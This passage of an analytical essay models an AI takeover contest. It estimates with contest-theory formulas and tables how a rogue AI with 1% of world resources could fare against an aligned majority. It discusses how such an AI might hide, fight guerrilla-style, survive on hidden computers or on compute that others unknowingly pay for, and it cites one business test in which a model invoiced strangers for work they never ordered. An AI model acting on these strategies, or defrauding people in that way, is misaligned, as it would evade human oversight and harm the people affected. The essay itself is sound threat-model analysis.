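The rising opportunity cost has little effect while the majority diverts about a tenth of its resources. In the last row, it cuts the majority's effort by more than a third, although the rogue AI's chance is small there anyway. The curve is only an illustration and is probably too gentle near the end, since people starve well before their consumption reaches zero.

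Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, model a person's chance of surviving to the next period as zero below a threshold of consumption, rising very steeply just above it and then levelling off. They suggest that a model of a richer economy might distinguish necessities, which make survival more likely, from luxuries, which are only pleasant.

Grossman and Mendoza find that when resources are scarce, people spend more time fighting over them, even though they have little to spare, because a little more food greatly improves their chances of survival. They point to Easter Island, where violence followed the loss of the palm trees, and to the outbreaks of violence that accompanied famines in premodern China. But in the basic version of their model, people give up leisure to fight, so fighting more doesn't leave them with less to eat.

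It therefore matters whether the majority spends food on the contest or stands to lose it. Taking workers off farms to build defences would become harder to bear as food ran short. But a rogue AI that attacked the food supply could provoke much stronger resistance than one that left it alone. Grossman and Mendoza also find that people fight harder now if they expect to be rich later, because survival is worth more to them. By this reasoning, a majority that expected AI to bring great abundance would have more reason to make sacrifices now.

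Wealth has a similar double effect. Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The power of money*, show that being richer lowers both the marginal cost of effort and the marginal benefit of winning, and that the net effect depends heavily on the kind of contest. People who already live comfortably lose little by giving up luxuries, but they also gain little from a somewhat larger share of the world's goods.

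## How far can total commitment make up for having less?

If a rogue AI and the majority both valued victory at 320 units, a little over three years of world output, and were evenly matched with no resource limits, each would spend a quarter of the prize, or 80 units, and have an even chance of winning. But if the rogue AI owns only 1 unit, it can spend only that. The majority then needs to spend less in response, so its best effort falls to about 17 units, and the rogue AI's chance of winning falls from 50% to 5.6%.

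To find the majority's best effort, hold the rogue AI's effort at r. The majority then chooses y to make

V_M · y/(r + y) − y

as large as possible. It stops where one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to the first term:

V_M · r/(r + y)² = 1

This rearranges to

y = √(V_M · r) − r

and the rogue AI's chance of winning, r/(r + y), becomes √(r/V_M). The last column of the table gives the smallest valuation at which the rogue AI would choose to spend its whole unit.

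| V_M | Majority's effort | Rogue AI's chance | V_r needed for total commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10% | 11.1 |
| 400 | 19 | 5% | 21.1 |
| 2,500 | 49 | 2% | 51.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1% | 101.0 |

In the first row, a rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources has a 10% chance of winning, because it commits everything and the majority commits only 9 of its 99 units. The majority could cut that chance to 1% by spending its other 90 units. But if it values victory at 100 units, the 9-point reduction in risk is worth only 9 units, so it keeps the 90.

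Because of the square root, the rogue AI's chance falls fairly slowly as the majority values victory more. To halve that chance, the majority has to double the total effort in the contest, and it will do that only if it values victory four times as much. When V_M reaches 10,000, the majority also spends everything, so the rogue AI's chance equals its share of resources and the paradox of power disappears. Raising V_M further changes nothing, because the majority has no more to spend.

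A valuation of 10,000 units is a hundred years of world output, which nobody could hand over, so it is easier to judge as a small trade. A majority with that valuation would give up 1% of a year's output to lower the rogue AI's chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points. That is a lot to give up for such a small reduction, though perhaps not absurd if defeat meant permanently losing control of the future.

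In general, the majority commits everything once V_M reaches T²/r, so it takes a higher V_M to reduce a smaller rogue AI's chance of winning to its share of resources. If the rogue AI had a tenth of a unit, its chance would exceed its share until the majority valued victory at 100,000 units. That chance would still be small, about 0.3% at V_M = 10,000.

The formula can also be used to infer how much the majority values victory from how much effort it makes. In Christiano's example, the majority spends a tenth of its resources, or 9.9 units, against an AI that spends everything. If the majority chose this effort freely, at a cost of one unit for each unit of effort, it would value victory at about 119 units, or 14 months of world output. If it spent 2.3 units, in line with peacetime military budgets, it would value victory at only 11 units, or about six weeks of output. People who understood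 what they stood to lose would surely value control of the world at more than that. An effort that low would therefore suggest that the majority had not noticed the danger, could not organise against it, or found resources very costly to divert.

Economists derived the same equilibrium for nations. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, covers a rich and a poor nation fighting over a resource that neither owns. When the poor nation commits everything it has to the fight and both fight equally well, the formulas in the notes reduce to the ones above and match every row of the table.

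The notes also misstate when the rich nation would use up its resources. They say this happens when the prize is worth four times those resources, which would be 396 units for the majority. But if the majority valued victory at 400 units, it would stop at 19 units of effort. Spending its ninety-ninth unit would lower the rogue AI's chance of winning by about 0.01 percentage points, a gain worth only 0.04 units. The notes' threshold is exact only when the two nations are equally wealthy.

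### When more zeal gains nothing

The rogue AI spends its last bit of resources only if doing so still raises its expected gain. This requires

V_r ≥ (r + y)²/y

Against a majority that spends 9 units, the threshold is 11.1, so an AI that valued victory only a ninth as much as the majority did would still commit everything. In the last row of the table, the threshold is about a hundredth of the majority's valuation.

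Below the threshold, the rogue AI's chance of winning depends on how much it values victory. If V_r = 5 and V_M = 100, it spends 0.23 units and has a 4.8% chance. The chance rises to 10% as V_r rises to 11.1, then stays there whether the AI values victory at 12 units or 12 million. *Sequential Contests with Synergy and Budget Constraints* has a similar result for two players who compete for one prize and then for another. When tight budget limits bind the players, how they divide their effort between the two stages does not depend on how much they value the prizes.

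An AI with a single overriding aim is therefore no more dangerous in this model than one with only a moderately strong desire to win. The rogue AI does well at V_M = 100 because the majority holds back, and nearly any rogue AI that thought the contest worth serious effort would exploit that.

The threshold is higher if the majority splits into rivals. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* gives a rule under which one of three contenders stays out if its unit cost divided by its valuation exceeds the sum of the other two's ratios. If two blocs each value control of the world at 100 units and fight each other as well as the rogue AI, and everyone's unit cost is 1, the AI stays out unless it values victory at more than 50 units. Above about 52 it commits its whole unit, but each bloc is then spending about 25, so the AI's chance of winning is only 2%. The blocs' arms race therefore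 protects them from the AI by accident, assuming that weapons built for use against the other bloc would also work against an AI, which is doubtful, and that neither bloc would try to use the AI against the other.

### When effort costs the majority more

Now let each unit of effort cost the majority a units of value. The majority stops at V_M · r/(r + y)² = a, and the rogue AI's chance becomes

√(a · r/V_M)

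Quadrupling the cost therefore doubles the rogue AI's chance, from 10% to 20% at V_M = 100 and from 2% to 4% at V_M = 2,500. At that cost, the majority commits everything only when V_M reaches 40,000. Even a tenfold cost raises the rogue AI's chance only about threefold, because the chance depends on the square roots of cost and valuation.

The lecture notes don't include a separate cost for each side, but they do allow one side to fight more effectively than the other. If each of the majority's units counted for only a quarter of one of the rogue AI's, the rogue AI's chance at V_M = 100 would again be 20%. The two handicaps have different effects at higher stakes. A majority with a high opportunity cost still has 99 full-strength units, and it can bring the rogue AI's chance down to 1% by committing them all. A majority that fights a quarter as well has the equivalent of fewer than 25 units.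 It would have committed all of them once V_M reached about 2,650, so the rogue AI's chance could never fall below 3.9%.

### What a committed rogue AI could bargain for

The prospect of a fight also affects what each side would accept without one. If both value the prize at 100 units, fighting leaves the rogue AI with an expected net gain of 9 units and the majority with 81, because together they spend the other 10. The Florida State notes point out that each side should prefer peace if negotiation gives it at least as much as war would. Any deal that gave the rogue AI between 9% and 19% of the prize would do that for both sides, assuming they could divide the prize.

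A rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources could therefore hold out for nine times its share. If both sides valued the prize at 10,000 units, the range would shrink to between 1% and 2%. Either deal would need to be enforced, because a side that disarmed would give the other a reason to attack.

### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer's 1991 model, which gave the paradox of power its name, is the previous section's contested-output model with both sides equally productive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas restate its main result, which is that at m = 1 each side spends a quarter of the combined resources, T/4, on fighting and takes half the output, however unequal their starting resources.

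A side with 30 units and a side with 70 would each spend 25, which is 83% of the poorer side's resources and 36% of the richer side's. Hirshleifer's explanation was that the poorer side has little to gain from adding to production and a lot to gain from taking what the other side makes. He called it the strong form of the paradox when the two sides end up with equal incomes, and the weak form when the gap in income is narrower than the gap in resources but doesn't close.

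The strong form requires the poorer side to own at least T/4, because it must be able to spend that much. Garfinkel and Skaperdas state this condition and set the remaining cases aside, so the result for a 1-to-99 split is an extension of their model. When the poorer side owns less than T/4, it spends all its resources, r, and the richer side spends √(rT) − r. The poorer side's share of output is then √(r/T), the square root of its share of resources. The table shows how this share grows with the rogue AI's size.

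| Rogue AI's resources | Majority's effort | Total output | Rogue AI's share | Rogue AI's goods | Majority's goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 20% | 16 | 64 |
| 9 | 21 | 70 | 30% | 21 | 49 |
| 16 | 24 | 60 | 40% | 24 | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

With 1 unit, the rogue AI ends up with nine times the goods it could have produced in peace. That ratio falls to four with 4 units and to one with 25, a quarter of the world's resources. With more than a quarter, the AI would be worse off fighting than it would be under secure property, although it would still take half of what was left.

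In every row, the rogue AI's goods equal the majority's effort, so defence spending is only half of the majority's total loss. Against a rogue AI with a hundredth of the world's resources, the majority spends 9 of its 99 units on defence and loses another 9 to the rogue AI.

The first row matches the earlier result for a fixed prize that the majority values at 100 units, even though the output at stake here is only 90. This is because the majority gives up only 0.9 units of goods for each unit of effort, since it would have kept only 90% of what that unit produced. A prize of 90 with 0.9 units given up per unit of effort leads to the same effort as a prize of 100 with 1 unit given up.

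In Hirshleifer's model, the paradox never goes away while the rogue AI is small, because the majority fights over goods and uses up goods to fight. Caring more about them raises both the benefit of effort and what the majority gives up to make it. The majority would never commit all 99 units, because it would have nothing left to defend. If the prize is fixed, such as control of the distant future, the majority can value winning at a hundred times this year's output and commit resources accordingly. Hirshleifer's model is probably the better fit for a rogue AI that siphons off income, and the fixed prize for one that tries to take permanent control. On these assumptions, total commitment helps an AI that siphons off income however much people mind the theft, but it helps one seeking permanent control only until people take the threat seriously enough.

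Hirshleifer also allowed the two sides' production to be complementary, so that each side's work makes the other's more valuable. In Luke Heley's *The Paradox of Power* (2022), an online implementation of such a model, total output is

A · (E_r^(1/s) + E_M^(1/s))^s

where E_r and E_M are the resources each side puts into production, A is overall productivity and s measures complementarity. At s = 1 this reduces to simple addition. When s is above 1, the first sliver of a side's productive work is extremely valuable, so the rogue AI would never commit quite everything. The effect is tiny at this scale. Even at s = 2, a rogue AI with 1 unit would hold back only about 1.3% of it, and the majority would still spend about 9. Trade with the rest of the world would barely distract so small an AI from fighting.

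### How much luck matters

All these figures assume that m, the decisiveness of the contest, is 1. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes one way to interpret decisiveness, in which each side's performance is its military capacity multiplied by a random shock, and the better performance wins. Larger shocks mean a lower m, and when m is near zero, effort has almost no effect on who wins. A rogue AI with a single unit would want luck to affect the outcome as much as possible.

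The table shows the majority's best effort and the rogue AI's chance of winning when the AI spends its whole unit on a fixed prize.

| m | Majority's effort, V_M = 100 | Rogue AI's chance | Majority's effort, V_M = 10,000 | Rogue AI's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 24.7% | 99 | 9.1% |
| 0.70 | 9.8 | 16.8% | 99 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0% | 99 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 27.1 | 0.1% |
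| 3.42 | 3.7 | 1.1% | 10.6 | 0.03% |

At V_M = 100, raising m from 1 to 2 lets the majority spend about a third less and still cut the rogue AI's chance of winning by more than two thirds. The contested-output model gives almost the same numbers at m = 2.

Low decisiveness is the more worrying case because the majority cannot fix it by committing more resources. At m = 0.5, the majority commits everything once it values victory (V_M) at about 2,400 units, yet the rogue AI still has a 9.1% chance of winning, nine times its share of resources. At m = 2, the majority would commit everything only if it valued victory at about 485,000 units, but it would have little need to commit that much.

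Two of the rows use estimates from real battles. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, fitted contest success functions to 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 188 observations from the Second World War. The ratio formula gave m = 0.70 for the seventeenth-century battles and 3.42 for the Second World War. The standard errors are about 0.12 and 0.68, so the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. At V_M = 100, the rogue AI has a 17% chance of winning with the lower estimate and a 1% chance with the higher one.

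Jia and Skaperdas give several reasons to treat such estimates with caution. The historians who coded the twentieth-century data knew who had won. Soldiers are only a proxy for the resources in a battle, and commanders may send more or fewer as the fighting develops, so the outcome can influence the measured effort. A battle is also much smaller than a war, and neither closely resembles a struggle with software. The estimates are more useful as a warning that m = 1 could be badly wrong in either direction.

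High decisiveness also makes the rogue AI's motivation matter more. When m is above 1 and the majority is far ahead, a small effort achieves almost nothing, and each addition to it helps more than the last. The rogue AI then does best by spending either everything or nothing. At m = 2 and V_M = 100, it must value victory at about 34 units for a 3% chance of winning to be worth spending a whole unit. At m = 3.42, it must value victory at about 91 units. An AI that values victory less than this would spend nothing, even if it would have spent everything at m = 1.

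Without the resource limit, two contenders have no equilibrium in fixed efforts once m exceeds 2. When the rogue AI cannot spend more than 1 unit, the majority has a fixed maximum to respond to, so the last row of the table is an ordinary equilibrium, provided that the AI cares enough to take part. With many contenders and no limits, even finding out whether a fixed-effort equilibrium exists can be much harder. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that this problem is NP-complete when many of the contenders have a decisiveness between 1 and 2, which means that nobody knows a fast general method.

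If the larger effort always wins, a contestant with less to spend has almost no chance. *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2025) gives formulas for two bidders with different limits. If the rogue AI's limit is 1 unit and both sides value winning at 100, the majority spends a full unit 99% of the time, and the rogue AI makes no effort 99% of the time. The rogue AI's overall chance of winning is 0.005%. That chance would be lower still if the rogue AI cared more about winning and the majority knew it, because the majority would spend the full unit more often. The majority becomes almost completely safe by using about 1% of its resources to match the most the rogue AI could spend.

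A rogue AI would therefore have good reason to avoid contests of this kind. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) draws on earlier work that links decisiveness to styles of warfare. Conventional war (m above 1) tends to reward the richer side by more than its share of resources, while guerrilla war (m below 1) tends to reward the poorer side. Sabotage, hidden copies and slow political influence look more like guerrilla war than conventional war. If the rogue AI can choose how to fight, the top rows of the table may be a better guide than the bottom ones.

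Low decisiveness also makes a long standoff more likely. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer found that rivals with no authority above them can keep coexisting only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and each side's income stays above what it needs to survive. A rogue AI that kept the struggle indecisive would still have to pay for electricity and hardware, and cutting those off might be easier for the majority than winning a fight.

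## Does a rogue AI really have nothing else to spend on?

The calculations so far let the rogue AI put its whole unit into the contest, which assumes that it has no desire to consume and no running costs. An AI system may not want holidays or a bigger house, but it still needs machines and power. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for letting AI agents trade on their own account, starts from the premise that an agent cannot run without computing power and energy.

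Upkeep here means spending that the rogue AI needs to stay in operation but that does not improve its chance of winning. Most of an AI system's bills are for computing, which it would also use to fight, so computing can count as either effort or upkeep. Machine time is effort when the AI uses it to attack the majority's defences, and upkeep when the AI uses it to earn rent money by translating manuals.

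### How much upkeep matters

Suppose upkeep takes half the rogue AI's resources, leaving 0.5 units for the contest. At V_M = 100, the majority's best effort falls from 9 units to 6.6, and the rogue AI's chance of winning falls from 10% to 7.1%. Its chance depends on the square root of its effort, so losing half the effort costs it less than a third of the chance. If a fraction u goes on upkeep, the chance is

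√((1 − u) · r/V_M)

| Spent on upkeep | Left for the contest | Majority's effort | Rogue AI's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 6.6 | 7.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4.8 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0% |

The rogue AI's chance of winning would fall to its share of the world's resources only if upkeep took 99% of what it has. But in the second row, a majority that didn't know about the upkeep and kept spending 9 units would cut that chance to 5.3%.

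The majority has overheads too. If it also had to spend a unit on upkeep for every unit of effort, its effort would take twice the resources, and the rogue AI's chance would return to exactly 10%. The effect of overheads on that chance therefore depends on how much more the rogue AI must spend than the majority for the same fighting power.

### Earning a living

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a break-even condition for an AI agent that funds itself. The agent's expected revenue must cover the cost of running the model, plus outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

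To connect that condition to the table, suppose a machine doing paid work earns e times what it costs to run. The rogue AI must then keep a fraction 1/e of its machines at paid work to cover the bills for all of them. In the 50% row, a machine at paid work earns twice what it costs to run, and in the 90% row it earns only 11% more than it costs. If e is below 1, paid work cannot support the AI, and it has to rely on savings, theft or electricity that someone else pays for.

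Recent tests put e well below 1. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each started five real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. The models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, had $1,000 for each business and no human help (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Claude's businesses made 11 sales in total and lost an average of $203 each. Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. GPT's made no sales but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, largely because GPT spent little.

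Few new businesses make a profit in their first 77 hours. The rules also barred cold outreach and required easy refunds, and a rogue AI would presumably ignore both. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives some idea of what happens without such rules. Seven models each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Total revenue was zero, but the experimenters halted that run and voided the invoices, so the result is weak evidence of what fraud would have earned.

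Simulated customers are easier to satisfy than real ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500.

Older evaluations look more favourable to the rogue AI than the business tests do, although they used weaker models. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, which splits self-replication into component tasks and tests each in a sealed environment with simulated payment and cloud services. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while the institute reported that two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The institute warned that the tasks were simpler than their real counterparts,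 and the losses in the later business tests suggest it was right, at least about money. Today's models would probably score higher on all the tasks.

Another result from 2025 is similarly dated. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. They concluded in April 2026 that there was still little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long.

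### What it costs to run a model

The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs test ran up about $2,800 in model usage charges and $360 in all other expenses. The model charges averaged about $5.60 per agent per hour over the 72 hours. An active hour cost more, because nearly all the agents chose to pause for most of the test.

An earlier trial points to a higher figure. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, from July 2026, one agent spent 24 hours trying to expand a phone app business. It brought in no new revenue and lost $447, of which only $99.50 came from its bank balance. If the other $347.50 was the cost of running the model, the model cost about $14.50 an hour.

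Qu and colleagues mention a cheaper model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about $1 an hour in some configurations. They also mention an agent that made roughly $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is about $1.19 an hour, slightly more than MiniMax M2.5 costs but only about a fifth of the $5.60. An AI that could outwit a world full of aligned systems would presumably not run on the cheapest model available.

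Electricity is a small part of these prices. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Bengio estimated that a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses around a million watts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that is $100 of electricity an hour, or one cent per chip. Newer chips draw several times as much power but still cost far more than the electricity they use.

Chips also wear out or become outdated. If replacing them took a fifth of the rogue AI's resources, that alone would lower its chance from 10% to 8.9%. It would probably also pay more than the majority for the same computing, because it could not openly sign a large contract or build a data centre in its own name.

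### Hired hands

Someone has to install the replacement chips. Until robots can do such work cheaply, a rogue AI would have to pay people or persuade them to help. Andon Labs has put AI systems in charge of human staff, and the results have been expensive. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café where an AI called Mona manages the human staff. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Some of the spending covered setup costs, and some went on things like 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff.

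*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

Managing people is also difficult. Luna, the AI manager of an Andon Labs shop in San Francisco, recruited two full-time workers, but the human company formally employs them (Shopifreaks, *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores*, 2026). A rogue AI would have no such company unless it found people willing to front one. Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the policy it had written itself (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Better memory would fix that sort of mistake, but a rogue AI would still have to pay wages and risk an employee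 working out who the employer is and telling someone.

### The price of hiding

To stay hidden, the rogue AI has to leave machines idle, turn down profitable work that would attract attention, and trade on worse terms. Secrecy may still be worth these losses, because the majority has no reason to raise its effort against an AI it hasn't noticed.

Suppose hiding uses up half the rogue AI's unit, and the unsuspecting majority spends 2.3 units on defence, in line with peacetime military budgets. The rogue AI's chance of winning is then 0.5/(0.5 + 2.3), or 18%, compared with 10% if it fought openly with its whole unit. On these numbers, hiding would be worthwhile until it used up about three quarters of the AI's resources. But a rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources would be very hard to overlook, so this reasoning applies better to a much smaller one.

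### Copies that stop cooperating

A rogue AI made of many copies counts as one contestant only if the copies keep working toward the same goal. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) discusses Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 in which AI agents hold their own money, pay their own running costs and create successors. Some agents survived and others died out, and the descendants came to behave differently from one another.

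*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* expects this on a much larger scale. Agents that earn more than they spend would survive and multiply, then mutate and compete. The essay rightly presents this as a warning, but it fits poorly with the idea of a single-minded rogue AI. Such selection would favour copies that spent their money on earning more and copying themselves, while a copy that spent everything on a struggle for control would leave fewer descendants.

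Supervision might prevent the drift, but it would take resources. When Anthropic wanted better results from Claudius, an AI that ran a shop from a small fridge, it appointed a second AI as chief executive, with sales targets and a reporting channel. The shop then took two models to run. Identical copies of one model might need much less supervision, at least until they began to modify themselves or build up different memories.

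### What AI labour saves

A rogue AI also has real savings to set against these costs. Once it has one working copy, another costs only machine time, with no childhood or training to pay for. At $5.60 an hour, an agent that never stopped would cost about $49,000 a year and work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. The agent draws no wages, but its operator makes somewhat similar payments to whoever owns the machines.

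One percent of a year's world output is more than a trillion dollars, which would keep about 20 million such agents running all year if enough chips were for sale at that price. The aligned majority can run AI systems on the same terms and has 99 times as much to spend on them. The rogue AI's cheap, tireless labour is therefore an advantage over people but not over the majority's AI systems.

A better reason to doubt that upkeep would hold a rogue AI back is that the majority may pay for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment, though they were weaker at strategy and stealth. The company would then unknowingly pay for the rogue AI's machines and electricity. More generally, the majority keeps power stations and networks running for its own use,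 and it cannot easily cut off a rogue AI without knowing which machines to unplug.

This support lasts only while the majority is unaware or unable to act. Relying on it also gives the rogue AI a stake in the majority's welfare. If the AI still depended on human engineers for power and spare parts after a victory, it would have to keep them fed, and so take over some of the spending that had put the majority at a disadvantage.

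### Krueger's hidden system

In 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger distinguished autonomous AI systems, which can act without direction, from those that are also self-sufficient and could keep going without people. Most of the costs above fall on systems that are autonomous but not self-sufficient. Krueger wants enforceable international limits on AI development before self-sufficient systems exist.

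Krueger also argues that a single hidden system could still prevail against a world that had noticed it. The argument draws on an exercise in Washington in which AI experts and former officials simulated a crisis. In the scenario, an AI visibly went rogue. The players took a few months to shut down AI servers around the world, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most players agreed that they had lost and that the AI would probably find a way to rebuild its power, perhaps by manipulating people or hacking.

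Krueger starts from the claim that if development continues as it is, some copy of a superintelligent AI will almost certainly go rogue eventually. The likelihood depends on how many copies people run and how reliable they are, and hardly at all on the rogue's wealth. Escaping before the shutdown takes mostly skill, though the players' slowness helps. Staying hidden also takes skill, but low running costs help more here than at the other stages. A few computers use very little electricity, and a dormant AI has no appetites to spend money on while it waits, so upkeep would not defeat a rogue AI of this size.

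Regaining power is the step that takes the most skill. Suppose the hidden computers are worth $1 million, roughly a millionth of the rogue AI's unit in the running example. To have a 10% chance of winning at V_M = 100, the AI would need each dollar of its effort to be about a million times as effective as a dollar of the majority's. Krueger's scenario doesn't require that ratio at the outset, because the AI could grow before it fought, but then it has to earn or steal its way up from almost nothing without anyone noticing. Current models have done badly at earning money. A superintelligent one might do far better, but the exercise can't show whether it would, because the players decided the outcome by their own judgement of what such an AI could do.

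By shutting everything down, the players also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with the rogue, so they faced it with much less than their nominal 99 units. Krueger thinks a rogue AI's prospects depend heavily on whether it faces only people or also other AI systems that are capable enough and free enough to act. But Krueger is uneasy about keeping such systems running as a defence, because people might then have to keep giving them more power as long as a rogue AI could be hiding.

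## How much must the majority keep back for human welfare?

The aligned majority has its own upkeep, because it includes about eight billion people who need food, shelter and medicine throughout the contest. Their needs set a welfare floor, c, the fraction of the majority's resources that must go to people and cannot be diverted to the contest. Most of what people consume lies above the floor. Families would rather keep their holidays and new phones, but they would give them up if they wanted victory enough. Giving up ordinary consumption is therefore an opportunity cost, which rises as the majority diverts more. The floor does not depend on how much people want to win, because below it they die or become too weak to work.

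With a floor of c, the majority can spend at most 99(1 − c) units. If it spends all of that and the rogue AI spends its single unit, the rogue AI's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 99(1 − c))

The last column of the table gives the valuation above which the majority would want to spend more than the floor allows.

| Floor (c) | Most the majority can spend | Rogue AI's chance | V_M above which the floor binds |
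|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 94.1 | 1.05% | 9,030 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 2.0% | 2,550 |
| 75% | 24.8 | 3.9% | 663 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 9.2% | 119 |
| 95% | 5.0 | 16.8% | 35 |

The majority starts so far ahead that it could set aside half its resources for human welfare and still hold the rogue AI to a 2% chance of winning. That chance rises steeply only when the majority sets aside nearly everything.

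A floor also has no effect unless the majority wants to spend more than the floor allows. At V_M = 100 the majority chooses to spend 9 units, and a 90% floor would still let it spend 9.9. Only a floor above 90.9% would reduce its spending. The threshold is the same when the two sides are equally productive and fight over output. In that kind of contest, the majority spends more against a larger rogue AI, but never more than a third of its resources if the AI holds at most a quarter of the world's, so a floor below two thirds would have no effect.

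The effect of a welfare floor on the rogue AI's odds of winning depends on m, the decisiveness of the contest. When both sides spend all they can, a floor that keeps back a share c of the majority's resources multiplies those odds by 1/(1 − c)^m. At m = 0.5, a 50% floor raises the rogue AI's chance of winning from 9.1% to 12.4%. At m = 2, the same floor quadruples its odds, but its chance rises only from about 0.01% to 0.04%.

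A 90% floor would produce the same 9.2% as Christiano's example, but the real floor may not be anywhere near that high.

### What basic needs cost

The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the international poverty line at $3.00 per person per day, or about $1,095 a year. We can estimate the world's population and output from its military spending in 2025, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (2026) puts at $2,887 billion, or $352 per person and 2.5% of world output. That gives about 8.2 billion people and $115 trillion of output. Keeping everyone at the poverty line would cost about $9 trillion a year, or 7.8% of output.

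That percentage is too high, because the two dollar figures are in different units. The poverty line is in purchasing-power dollars, which adjust for the fact that a dollar buys more in Dhaka than in Zurich, while the $115 trillion is at market exchange rates. World output is roughly 50% larger in purchasing-power dollars, so basic needs cost about 5% of it. If the majority kept back only that share and spent the rest on the contest, the rogue AI would have a 1.05% chance of winning.

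The line is very modest. The World Bank's *Further strengthening how we measure global poverty* describes the original version as the daily cost of meeting basic needs in a low-income country. The World Bank's higher lines of $4.20 and $8.30 would take about 7% and 14% of output by the same arithmetic. Even $30 a day for everyone, ten times the basic line, would take about half of output.

The 5% estimate may be too low. The majority must keep the water mains, power grid and hospitals running, and surveys of household spending largely miss what governments pay for. The estimate also assumes that every dollar's worth of food reaches someone who needs it. Adjusting for prices doesn't account for differences in circumstances, such as the heating that a person in a northern city needs and a farmer in the tropics does not.

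On the other hand, people can survive below the line. According to the World Bank's *Measuring Poverty*, around one person in ten lives in extreme poverty. The majority doesn't provide this floor for everyone today, and it could keep fighting without doing so. For an aligned majority, some of the 5% is therefore a moral commitment. A floor between 5% and 25% seems plausible to me once public services are included. Across that range, the rogue AI's chance of winning against an all-out majority rises from 1.05% to 1.3%.

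### What people have given up in wartime

Households consume a little more than half of world output. If basic needs take 5% of that output, people could do without about nine tenths of household consumption, though they would rather keep it. Much of the remaining output is investment, which the majority could also divert for a few years if it accepted lower output later.

Governments currently divert very little of this, although by SIPRI's count military spending has grown for eleven years in a row. Countries at war divert much more. SIPRI estimates that Ukraine spent 40% of its output on its military in 2025, up from 3.7% in 2016. Several of the main powers in the Second World War spent an even larger share. The table applies each country's share to the majority's 99 units.

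| Country and year | Military share of output or income | Majority's effort at that share | Rogue AI's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 29% |
| Russia, 2025 | 7.5% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Italy, 1941 | 23% | 22.8 | 4.2% |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 40% | 39.6 | 2.5% |
| United States, 1944 | 42% | 41.6 | 2.3% |
| Britain, 1943 | 55% | 54.5 | 1.8% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 61% | 60.4 | 1.6% |
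| Germany, 1943 | 70% | 69.3 | 1.4% |
| Japan, 1944 | 76% | 75.2 | 1.3% |

(The Soviet figure uses prewar prices and the others use the prices of the time. This matters little for the United States and Germany, but Soviet weapons became cheaper and food dearer during the war, so at wartime prices the Soviet share would look much smaller.)

Britain is a better guide than Japan or Germany to what a country can sustain. It spent more than half its income on the war for several years without a major breakdown in its supplies of food or power. Taken at face value, Japan's 76% means people can live for a while on less than a quarter of national income, but the Japanese economy collapsed soon afterwards. Germany's economy also collapsed once heavy bombing coincided with invasion from both east and west.

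These shares show only roughly what civilians had left. Military budgets pay for soldiers' meals and clothing, so part of the money met basic needs, and by 1944 the main powers had more than 43 million people in uniform. Britain and the Soviet Union also received American aid. Ukraine relies on foreign donors for much of its civilian budget, and SIPRI counts financial military aid as the donor's spending, so Ukraine's 40% excludes it. A majority that included nearly the whole world would have no outside donors.

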